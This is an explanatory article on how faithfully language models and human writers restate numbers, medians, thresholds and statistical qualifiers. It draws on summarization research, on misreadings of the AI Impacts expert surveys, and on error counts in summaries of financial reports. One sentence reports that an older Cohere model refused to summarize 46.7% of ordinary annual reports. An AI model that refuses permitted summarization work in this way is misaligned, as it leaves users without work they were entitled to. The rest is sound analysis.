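# How Faithfully Language Models Restate Numbers, Quantifiers and Statistical Qualifiers

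## What counts as a faithful restatement of a quantitative claim?

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which pieces tend to follow which. People often use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models, to restate what somebody else has written, for example to condense a medical paper or answer a question from a company's files. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes summarization as shortening a document while keeping its information. Paraphrase changes the wording and has to keep the whole meaning. In retrieval-based answering, a search system fetches passages relevant to a user's question and the model writes an answer from them, often using a passage written to address a different question.

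Many of the documents that people want restated contain quantitative claims. A quantitative claim gives an amount, share, probability, comparison or statistical result, together with the words that fix what it measures. Take an invented sentence from the report of a migraine trial:

> Among adults who completed the trial, those taking 20 mg of the drug daily had a median of 6 migraine days over 12 weeks, compared with 9 for those taking placebo (difference 3 days; 95% confidence interval 1 to 5).

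The median is the middle patient's count, so at least half of the patients on the drug had 6 migraine days or fewer. The confidence interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

One faithful restatement is "Of the people who finished the trial, the median patient on 20 mg a day had 6 migraine days in 12 weeks, and the median patient on placebo had 9." It leaves out the interval and changes nothing else. Another is "Among people who finished the 12-week trial, the median number of migraine days was a third lower on 20 mg a day than on placebo." The source doesn't state that fraction, but it follows from the medians of 6 and 9. "Patients on the drug had 6 migraines a month" is unfaithful because it turns the source's median of 6 migraine days in 12 weeks into 6 migraines a month.

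### The parts of the claim

The last restatement goes wrong in several places at once. Changing one part at a time makes it easier to see what each contributes.

| Part | Source | Altered version | What the alteration does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 6 | 5 | Understates the count |
| Unit | migraine days | migraine attacks | One attack can last several days, so 6 days may be only 2 or 3 attacks |
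| Statistic | median | mean | A few patients with very frequent migraines pull the mean up and leave the median where it was |
| Group | adults who completed the trial | adults who enrolled | Brings in the people who dropped out, perhaps because the drug did not help them |
| Condition | 20 mg daily | 40 mg daily | Credits the result to another dose |
| Period | over 12 weeks | per month | Nearly triples the rate |
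| Comparison | 9 on placebo | 9 before treatment | Credits the drug with any improvement that would have come anyway |
| Uncertainty | 1 to 5 days | 2.5 to 3.5 days | Makes a rough estimate look precise |

Researchers who extract measurements from scientific papers use a similar breakdown. MeasEval, a 2021 competition, asked participants to extract the quantity, its unit and any modifier, then the measured entity, the measured property and any qualifier (Avram, Zaharia and colleagues, *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 8*, 2021). *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) defines the entity as the object or event and the property as what was measured about it. In biomarker research, qualifiers such as the choice of body fluid, assay, population, threshold or timing can change a measurement drastically, according to *Quantitative Evidence Mining for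 Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026).

People agree much less about the words surrounding a number than about the number itself. For *MeasHalu* (2026), two annotators independently labelled 135 passages. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.921 for the quantity, 0.639 for the measured entity and 0.416 for the qualifier. The passages contained unfamiliar units and complicated expressions by design, so agreement may be higher on ordinary text. Still, a checker who is unsure which words qualify a number will also be unsure whether a restatement has kept them.

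The parts of a quantitative claim do fail separately in practice. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) lists cases from papers by AI research agents, including a baseline run's score credited to the proposed method. A misattributed number like this one appears in the source, but the restatement ties it to the wrong quantity, group, period or experiment, whereas a fabricated number has no basis in the source. A restatement can also get the group wrong while every figure is correct. Raters for *ScientistCrew* (2026) checked 618 numbers in five AI-written papers and found one wrong. The typical remaining mistake was a conclusion that went beyond the methods or settings the researchers had tested.

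### Faithfulness and factuality

A restatement is faithful if it agrees with its source, even if the source is wrong, and factual if it agrees with the world. Suppose the trial report gives the drug group's median as 6 because of a misprint, and the real figure is 8. A summary that gives 6 is faithful but false. If a model gives 8 because its training data included the correction, its summary is true but unfaithful.

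Maynez and colleagues drew this distinction for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They counted any content the article didn't support as a hallucination, intrinsic if the model garbled the article's own material and extrinsic if it added outside information. Misattributed numbers are therefore intrinsic, and fabricated numbers are extrinsic. An extrinsic addition can be correct. One article about the race for London mayor never gave the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and a model's summary both correctly added "2016".

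Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in the field on whether a summary may add information that is not in its source. They favoured tolerating additions that are factual, but their own counts are a reason for caution. More than 70% of the summaries from PTGEN, TConvS2S, Trans2S and BERTS2S contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, those that added information, were wrong. These systems are long obsolete, and the counts cover all kinds of content, not just quantities.

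*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines a statement *s* as attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The test does not consider whether *s* is true, and the paper leaves the trustworthiness of *P* to a separate measure of source quality. This stricter test seems right for numbers, because anyone who sees an 8 in a summary of the trial will assume that the trial reported 8.

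### Distortion and omission

A distortion changes part of a claim, while an omission leaves part of it out. Every summary omits something, so evaluators often score the two separately. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) computes faithfulness as the share of a summary's sentences without factual errors, and completeness as the share of the document's key facts that the summary covers. A one-line summary can therefore score perfectly on faithfulness even if it covers almost none of the key facts.

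Many omissions are harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 discharge notes drafted by the model Y-KNOT-EDN, which found six omissions and one invented detail. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for each of the six cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item the model had.

An omission misleads when readers make a wrong assumption about what was left out. Without "who completed the trial", readers will assume the migraine result covers everyone who took part. Without "median", many will assume an average. Without the placebo figure, readers can't tell whether 6 migraine days is a good result. Omitting the interval does little harm when it is narrow, but here the true difference could be as small as one day, so giving only "3 days" overstates how certain the result is.

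What a faithful restatement must include also depends on its purpose. A newspaper can leave out a drug's dose, but a note to the prescribing doctor cannot. *FACTWASH* (2026), a paper on AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, likewise says that a news summary may drop the attribution "according to the AP", but a memory that an AI system stores for later use should keep it.

Sometimes a restatement loses the kind of claim the source was making. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a published example written by human authors rather than models. A survey of 220 papers had reported how many focus groups researchers ran (mean 8.4, median 5, range 1 to 96). A later paper cited the survey among recent studies that it said had recommended three, but the survey had recommended no number. The survey team examined 205 articles that referred to their survey and found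 that 50.7% had turned its description of what researchers did into a rule about what researchers should do.

### Rounding, conversion and derivation

Other changes alter the number but leave the claim intact. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, note that summaries may legitimately round, convert units or derive values, and their automatic metric allows for all three. It counts any figure within 5% of the original as a match, such as "approximately 2.5 million" for 2,487,000.

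However, a fixed percentage is a crude limit on rounding. Accuracies of 95% and 99.5% are within 5% of each other, but a test with the lower accuracy makes ten times as many errors. Rounding a p-value of 0.054 to 0.05 changes it by only 0.004, but can bring a result to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A better rule, though harder to automate, is that rounding is legitimate if no conclusion the reader might draw depends on the lost digits.

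Rounding is also legitimate in only one direction, since a restatement can drop digits but shouldn't add digits the source doesn't give. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts solar-cell measurements from papers and then searches each paper for the extracted number. An extracted efficiency of 21.3% passes if the paper contains 21.3, 0.213 or "21%", and an extracted 0.548 volts passes if the paper contains 548 millivolts. The 0.213 and the 548 are exact conversions. Accepting "21%" is riskier, because the paper may never have contained the extra decimal.

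A conversion is not exact if it depends on an assumption. A patient who had 6 migraine days over a 12-week trial averaged 2 per four weeks. Saying that the patient had 2 in every four weeks assumes the days were evenly spread, when all 6 may have fallen in the first four weeks.

A figure derived from the source's numbers is faithful only if the arithmetic is valid for that type of statistic. Totals can be added, and Katwe and colleagues accept $2.5 billion for a half-year from quarters of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion. Adding medians, however, is not valid. Suppose three patients had 0, 1 and 4 migraine days in the first six weeks, and the same three had 5, 0 and 1 in the next six. The median is 1 in each period, which adds up to 2, but the patients' totals are 5, 1 and 5, so the median over the full 12 weeks is 5. Averaging percentages from groups of different sizes also gives wrong results.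 If 40% of 50 women and 20% of 150 men improved, the overall share is 25%, not the 30% that a plain average gives.

Even an auditor checking a number can choose the wrong inputs. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports two audits of numbers that AI writing agents had put into draft papers. The second audit disagreed with 17 of 40 errors that the first had reported. In about 10 of the 17, the first auditor had followed a calculation that produced a different quantity because it used the wrong baseline, another denominator or a neighbouring arm of the experiment.

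### Where annotation guidelines disagree

Every measured error rate rests on annotators who decided, sentence by sentence, which of these changes to allow. Their guidelines differ.

Standards of faithfulness differ on rounding. In one example from VeriCite, Liu and colleagues' dataset, a source reports 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one, and a citation gives the gain as "300 more". The annotators labelled this a numeric error because the difference is 278. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also calculated 278 but accepted the citation as "a reasonable approximation". Both verdicts are defensible, since 278 rounds to 300 at one significant figure, but 300 is 8% too high and would fail even the 5% tolerance used by Katwe and colleagues. Adding "about" before "300" would have removed most of the disagreement.

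Guidelines also differ on how specific a restatement must be. Min and colleagues had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B debate each summary sentence, one arguing for it, one against it and one adjudicating, and their human annotators saw the adjudicator's tentative label before deciding. The adjudicator's instructions allow omitted details, broader or more specific terms than the original's, and appropriate generalizations, provided that the original meaning supports them. Wrong numbers count as errors. Liu and colleagues count both over-generalization and over-specificity as errors, and their example of over-generalization is a finding about Twitter restated as one about all online social media. The proviso about original meaning narrows the gap between the two guidelines, but the annotator must still decide when a broader term stops being harmless. That decision matters a lot in quantitative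 claims, because replacing "adults who completed the trial" with "patients" also changes the denominator.

Some restatements also depend on outside knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a restatement that gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but a reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that existing guidelines don't specify how much outside knowledge an annotator may use, and that the "generic hearer" of Rashkin and colleagues obscures the problem because real annotators know different things. Their example is a summary that turns wearing a green jacket into winning the Masters golf tournament,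 which is obvious to anyone who follows golf but otherwise seems unsupported.

Their remedy is a separate label. Write *D* for the document, *E* for knowledge of the world and *s* for the sentence under test. The sentence is Out-Dependent if the document alone does not imply it but the document and world knowledge together do:

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad (E \cup D) \vDash s$$

On this definition the 558 minutes would be Out-Dependent. A sentence is Fabricated if it does not contradict the document but is not implied by the document and outside knowledge together. A sentence is Ambiguous if it is faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. In their prompt for model judges, Ding and colleagues also allow a sentence to be weaker or less certain than the document, but not stronger, which matters for hedges.

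One case from Ding and colleagues shows how widely annotators can disagree about whether a summary restates a number faithfully. A golf report described a day with five holes-in-one, two of them by Camilo Villegas, which equalled a record from 2002. A summary described Villegas as "scoring two holes-in-one, tying the record", which attached the record to his two holes-in-one instead of the day's five. Ding and colleagues label the sentence Fabricated, but of the four annotators who had judged it for FaithBench, an earlier benchmark, one had called it benign and two questionable.

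The measured error rate depends considerably on whether annotators allow outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen3-8B and other models, and found about 15% unfaithful and a further 9% Out-Dependent. These figures cover all content, not only quantities. An annotator who forbids outside knowledge would count both groups as errors, raising the rate from about 15% to about 24%.

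Medical studies have the same difficulty. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters marked a model's clinical inferences as hallucinations because nobody had said them on the call, but did not report them as inaccurate. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used an automated check that found a hallucination rate of 40.6% in plain-language summaries written by human experts and 9.6% in scientific summaries written by language models. The two sets came from different data, but the most likely reason for the large gap is that the experts had added explanations for lay readers. Raters applying a strict rule would count such helpful background as error, but a loose rule allows numbers that the source never gave. Error rates from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare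 without reading both sets of guidelines.

### Why readers miss a wrong number

"A median of 9 migraine days" is as grammatical and believable as "a median of 6", so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone that the number is wrong. Someone who reads a summary to avoid reading the source will not have the source open to check.

People make a related mistake with words. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reviews experiments by Erickson and Mattson in which participants gave such answers to 52.3% of the distorted questions, even after a warning that some questions might be distorted. Moving the wrong name to the front of a true-or-false statement reduced this to 26.5%. The experiments did not involve numbers, but the participants already knew the correct answer, whereas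 someone reading about an unfamiliar trial does not. Fluent prose probably makes errors even harder to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that users of language models overestimate the reliability of the answers, largely because their wording is coherent.

Expertise helps catch some errors. The only fabrication in the emergency-department audit was a record of procedures that nobody had performed, and all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed it.

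*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. Software also has trouble catching them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all deletions of information.

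## What goes wrong when a median is restated as a share of people?

When a survey asks people for a probability, the median, or middle answer, is easy to confuse with a share of people because both are percentages. A median number of migraine days is hard to confuse in this way. "The median respondent put the risk at 10%" can easily be misstated as "10% of respondents think it will happen", which describes how many people expect the event instead of how likely the middle respondent thinks it is.

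### What a median reveals about shares

The threshold share *S*(*t*) is the fraction of respondents who answered *t* or more:

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{number of respondents who answered } t \text{ or more}}{\text{number of respondents}}$$

A median *m* is a value with at least half of the answers at or above it and at least half at or below it. Because at least half are at or above *m*, *S*(*m*) is at least one half. Because at least half are at or below *m*, at most half can be higher than *m*. So:

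$$S(m) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(t) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for every } t > m$$

If a source gives only a median of 10%, "at least half of respondents answered 10% or more" is a faithful restatement. The exact share could be much higher, and would be 100% if everyone answered 10%.

If the source instead gives only the share, and *S*(10%) is 48%, the median must be below 10%, because a median of 10% or more would require at least half of the respondents to have answered 10% or more. Its exact value depends on what the other 52% answered. The median is 9% if they all answered 9%, and 0 if they all answered 0.

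A median of 5% leaves *S*(10%) almost completely open. It can be anything from zero to one half.

None of this shows how many people expect the event, if expecting it means thinking it more likely than not. A median of 5% shows only that at most half of them do. The mean can set a tighter limit. The answers of 50% or more add at least half of those respondents' share of the group to the mean, so that share can't be more than twice the mean. With a mean of 14%, at most 28% of respondents can have answered 50% or more.

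### An example with ten answers

Suppose ten people estimate the probability of some event and answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 50%. The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 108, so the mean is 10.8%. Four of the ten answers are 10% or higher, so *S*(10%) is 40%.

"40% expect the event" is false, because nobody put the chance above 50%. Four people gave it a chance of at least 10%, but two of them said exactly 10%, so they think it nine times as likely not to happen.

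"10% of respondents expect it" turns the threshold into a share of people. One person in ten did answer 50%, which supports the claim if even odds count as expecting. If that person had answered 30%, the median and *S*(10%) would be the same, but nothing would support the claim.

"The typical respondent says 10%" is wrong too, since the middle answer and the most common answer are both 5%. The mean is close to 10% only because one person answered 50%, and the other nine answers average 6.4%.

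Other groups can have the same median and very different shares:

| Answers (%) | Median | Mean | *S*(5%) | *S*(10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 | 5% | 10.8% | 70% | 40% |
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5% | 4.8% | 70% | 0% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |

The last group has an even number of answers, so its median is, by convention, the midpoint of the middle two. That midpoint is 5%, but nobody in the group answered 5%, so "The median respondent says 5%" would be false.

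### The 2022 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to turn out very badly. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

One question asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Random subsets of respondents also received one of two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause it, and the other for the probability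 that human inability to control future advanced AI would. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later paper by the survey team (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), gives the number of people who answered each question.

| Outcome in the 2022 question | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | At most half, from the median |
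| Extinction or severe disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | At least half, from the median |

The 48% figure applies only to the question about an extremely bad outcome. The mean answer to that question was 14%, and 25% of respondents answered 0.

The 10% median for loss of control is odd, because loss of control is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. AI Impacts points out that different random subsets answered the two questions, so the difference could be noise. It could also come from the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a general one. The gap between 5% and 10% may also reflect only a small difference in answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few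 people change their answers. On the question about an extremely bad outcome, the median would have doubled if a little over 2% more of the respondents had answered 10%.

### "Half of AI researchers"

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) wrote in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* that half of those surveyed gave a chance of 10% or more to human extinction or similar disempowerment, and compared this with boarding a plane that half of its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. The claim about half the respondents is correct if they meant the question about loss of control, since a median of 10% means that at least half answered 10% or more. But they didn't mention loss of control, and without it their description fits the more general question, whose median was 5%. They also put the number of respondents at over 700, although only 162 people had answered the question about loss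 of control. They described the respondents as "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts had selected them for their conference papers and not for their employers.

A month later the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that "half of AI researchers" put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 10% or more. He kept the survey's threshold but applied the result to all AI researchers, which assumes that people who didn't reply would have answered much like those who did. The 48% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome were about 268 people, or 6% of those AI Impacts had contacted.

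AI Impacts argues for that assumption in its *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the 2023 round. It reports that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median of 5% on the extinction questions as the other respondents. That makes it plausible to extend the result beyond those who answered, but this is still an inference, and adding "of those who responded" would let the reader see it.

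Tegmark also shortened the outcome to extinction. The *FAQ* acknowledges that this can mislead, because some respondents had other catastrophes in mind and nobody knows how much probability they gave to literal extinction.

People who criticised the claim made similar mistakes. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a repost of a 2023 critique, sums up the claim as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us". This repeats the "40% expect the event" error, because giving something a 10% chance does not mean believing it will happen. The critique also objects to a response rate of 4% (162 answers out of 4,271), but the response rate was 17%. The team had put the question to only a random subset of respondents, so most of the missing people had never seen it.

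### "Median 10% believe"

A post by Denreik on the forum LessWrong partly turns a median into a share of people. In a list of evidence about what experts think, Denreik cites the loss-of-control result from AI Impacts' page, which gives the answer as "Median 10%" directly below the question. The post changes this to "Median 10% believe that", followed by the outcome. The original 10% is the middle respondent's answer, but adding "believe that" makes it read as a group of people.

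A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected, and Denreik corrected the sentence twice. In the first correction, 48% of those who answered assigned "a median 10% chance", which still made no sense, because each person gave only one answer and a median summarizes several. In the second, 48% assigned at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control. This version made sense, so its error was harder to notice. The 48% came from the question about an extremely bad outcome, and the share for loss of control was at least half, as Nesov also pointed out.

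AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that a median of 5% does not mean that about 5% of people expect an extremely bad outcome, "which would be much less alarming". The same page reports that 9% of respondents put the probability of such an outcome at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016. Anyone who misread the loss-of-control median as "10% of researchers expect disaster" would therefore be close to the 9% figure, but only by luck, because the loss-of-control question didn't measure how many researchers expect disaster.

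### The 2023 survey in the press

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who answered at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Restating only the median would miss both declines.

Much of the coverage attributed the median to researchers as a group. A typical headline was Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines as all variations on that theme. Katja Grace (2022), who led the survey, had used a similar shorthand in a summary of the 2022 results, labelling one of them "P(extremely bad outcome)=5%", but her next sentence explained that this was the median respondent's answer. The Gizmodo headline has no such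 explanation after it, and readers could easily take 5% for a consensus, even though the answers ranged from 0 to very high.

Some reporters mislabeled the statistic. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called the 5% medians on two of the extinction questions the "mean prediction". On the related question about extremely bad outcomes, the mean was 9%, nearly twice the median, because a minority of high answers raised it.

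Others dropped the words, such as "at least", that make a number a threshold. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* reports that 58% of the scientists "believe that there is a 5% chance" of extinction or another catastrophe. The 58% had answered 5% or more, but the wording puts all of them at exactly 5%, including the 38% of respondents who said at least 10%.

A correct restatement needs no more words than a wrong one. Scientific American wrote that half of respondents predicted a probability of 5% or more, which follows from the median. Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) attributed "a 5% or greater chance" to a majority of respondents. A later web page about the 2022 round, If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, kept both "48 percent of respondents" and "at least". However,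 it called conference authors "attendees" and gave 738 as the number surveyed, when 559 people had answered that question.

The survey paper by Grace and colleagues misstates a threshold in one place. Its abstract gives 51% as the highest share of respondents in 2023, on any version of the question, who put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at "at least" 10%. The results section gives the same 51% for people who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. "At least" is correct, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median on that question would be above 10%, and the paper reports medians of 5% or 10% for all the extinction questions. The difference can be large when many people choose a round number. In the ten-answer example, 40% answered at least 10% and only 20% answered more. Felton quoted the "greater than" sentence accurately from an early version of the paper, so his article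 repeated the error.

### Other swaps between statistics

Language models can mix up other pairs of statistics in the same way, keeping the number but changing what it measures. A presence check, which only looks for the number in the source, would miss many of these errors.

Relative and absolute risk are one such pair. Suppose 4 in 100 patients have a stroke on placebo, and 3 in 100 on a drug. The drug lowers the risk by 25% in relative terms and by 1 percentage point in absolute terms. "The drug reduces the risk of stroke by 25%" is faithful, though unhelpful without the starting risk. "The drug prevents a stroke in 25% of patients" overstates the effect by a factor of 25, because the drug prevents about one stroke per 100 people who take it.

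Percent and percentage points also differ. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of AI researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, which is a fall of 10 percentage points, or about 21%. A summary that reports "a 10% fall" implies that the share dropped only to about 43%.

A share of a subgroup can also be mistaken for a share of the whole. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That is 48% of 68%, or about 33% of all respondents. A summary that drops "of these optimists" implies that 48% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance, when the overall figure was 58%. In 2022, 48% was also the share who gave at least a 10% chance, so someone summarizing both rounds could easily attach the figure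 to the wrong year and threshold.

### Whether language models make these swaps

The restatements of the surveys were written by people, so they don't show how often a language model would make the same mistakes. We found no test from 2025 or 2026 that isolates the median swap, the confusion of relative with absolute risk, or the confusion of percent with percentage points, though two papers from 2026 come close.

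*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) studies how language models check claims rather than how they write them. In one example, a model without special training for the task fails to notice that an altered claim puts US unemployment in February 2020 at "six percent", when the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 3.5%. Training on altered claims helped a good deal. On the hardest alterations, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters (the values a model learns) outperformed 32-billion-parameter models without this training. The paper lists denominators among the things a checker has to interpret, but its alterations change the number itself. A model that misses "six percent" for 3.5% seems unlikely to do better when a median is restated as a share of people and the number is still correct, though nobody appears to have measured this.

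*Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) tested how well models estimate percentages from collections of social-media posts and found the largest errors on questions about narrow groups. GPT-5.4-Mini's error score (lower is better) was 0.294 to 0.423 on the simplest data and 0.445 to 0.517 on questions about specific groups. Many of the models, including Llama-3.3-70B, did no better than random guessing. Working out percentages is harder than copying them from a source, but the paper attributes the larger errors partly to the difficulty of identifying the reference group. A model also has to keep track of that group when it restates a statistic.

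The median swap would be easy to test directly with lists like those in the ten-answer example. A researcher could give a model a short report containing only the median, 5%, and ask for a one-sentence summary. If the summary is true of the first list but false of the second, it makes a claim that the median doesn't support. Repeating the test with "mean" in place of "median" would show whether the model's wording depends on which statistic the report gives.

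## How often do models get numbers wrong when summarizing one document?

No test isolates the median swap, but researchers have counted wrong numbers of all kinds in summaries. The problem predates ChatGPT, and by 2020 researchers had built a system called HERMAN to reduce wrong quantities in summaries. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) made a detailed hand count of the wrong numbers in summaries of company reports. The models they tested are long obsolete, but their way of sorting the errors is still useful.

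### Wrong numbers in summaries of financial reports

Cao and colleagues had five models summarize one section from each of 1,000 annual reports that US companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The section, in which managers explain the year's results, averaged about 17,000 words and 480 numbers, and more than half of the numbers appeared only in tables. Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 wrote summaries of about 225 words, with an average of 11.09 and 11.56 numbers respectively. GPT-4's summaries were almost twice as long but averaged only 5.81 numbers. The other two models did too badly to study further. GPT-3.5 put no numbers in 831 of its 1,000 summaries, and Cohere's model refused to summarize 46.7% of the reports.

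The lead author then checked the numbers in summaries of 20 randomly chosen reports by hand. For each number, the author collected every sentence in the report that contained it, in any format, and looked for one that used it the same way. If none did, the author searched the whole report before recording an error. The team had tried to automate this check with GPT-4, but the model had trouble interpreting the statements.

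| Type of error | Example from a summary | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | Net income of $39 million in 2018 and $33 million in 2017, with no source in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Arithmetic error | $600 million in unsecured term loans, when the report lists one of $300 million and one of $250 million | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | A $144 million write-down of intangible assets, wrongly rounded from a table | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
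| Misattributed number ("context mismatch") | Marketplace subscriptions as 89% of 2018 revenue, when the report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017 | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| All errors | | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

The percentages are shares of all the numbers checked. For Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, the four types add up to less than the total.

Misattributed numbers were the most common type of error for all three models. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that models still have trouble connecting numbers with the words that describe them. GPT-4's results fit that explanation. It copied most of its numbers straight from the report, made no arithmetic errors and fabricated nothing. Copying keeps the digits correct, but the model can still attach them to the wrong item or year, and a report with 480 numbers has many to confuse. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which $75 million of profit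 becomes $75 million of debt.

About 24% of the numbers in Claude 2.0's summaries (2.66 out of 11.09) did not appear in the report, but most of these were not errors. Claude produced 86.36% of them by rounding, subtracting or working out a rate of change. For instance, it might take a figure in millions from a table and give it in billions. Checking only whether each number appeared in the report would therefore have flagged mostly legitimate numbers and passed the misattributed ones.

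The sample is too small to show which of the three models was most accurate. The percentages are consistent with 16 errors in 247 numbers for Claude 2.0, 10 in 252 for Claude 2.1 and 7 in 122 for GPT-4. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4% to 10%, 2% to 7% and 3% to 11%, so they overlap heavily. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because these intervals treat every number as an independent trial, and errors within the same report may well be correlated.

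The labels also depend on a single annotator's judgement. This matters most for misattributed numbers, since annotators agree much less about the words that qualify a number than about the number itself. The label in the 89% example is debatable. If subscriptions made up 89% of revenue in both years, they made up 89% in 2018, so the summary follows from the report and only omits 2017. Only about 14 of the numbers checked were labelled as misattributed, so deciding a few cases like this one differently would noticeably change the rates.

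### Recovering masked numbers

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same kind of document with a method that needs far less hand labelling. They hid one number in a sentence from a company's annual report and asked the model to recover it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. For example, to complete "revenue increased by ___ in 2024 compared to 2023", the model would have to find both years' revenue and calculate the change. A hint told the model whether to give a percentage or an amount, because either could be correct.

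The main test set has 2,406 hidden numbers from the 2024 filings of 453 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each report came with about 19 tables on average. An answer counted as correct if it included the original's unit and matched the original number when both were rounded to the precision of the less precise one. For example, "$1,230 million" would match "USD 1.23 billion".

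| Model | Correct overall | Correct value | Correct unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.2% | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.0% | 40.9% | 42.5% |

These are five of the 16 models tested, and all have newer successors. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were in the unit. It got the value wrong only 2.2% of the time, less often than Claude Sonnet 4. Some unit errors matter more than others, since readers can usually guess a missing dollar sign but may not be able to tell whether "5" means 5% or $5.

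Weaker models often lost the scale of a number, such as by answering "$150" instead of "$150 million". Zhang and colleagues calculate that correcting this one mistake would raise Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. Financial tables often state the scale once, in a heading, so a model can copy the right digits from a cell and still be wrong by a factor of a million.

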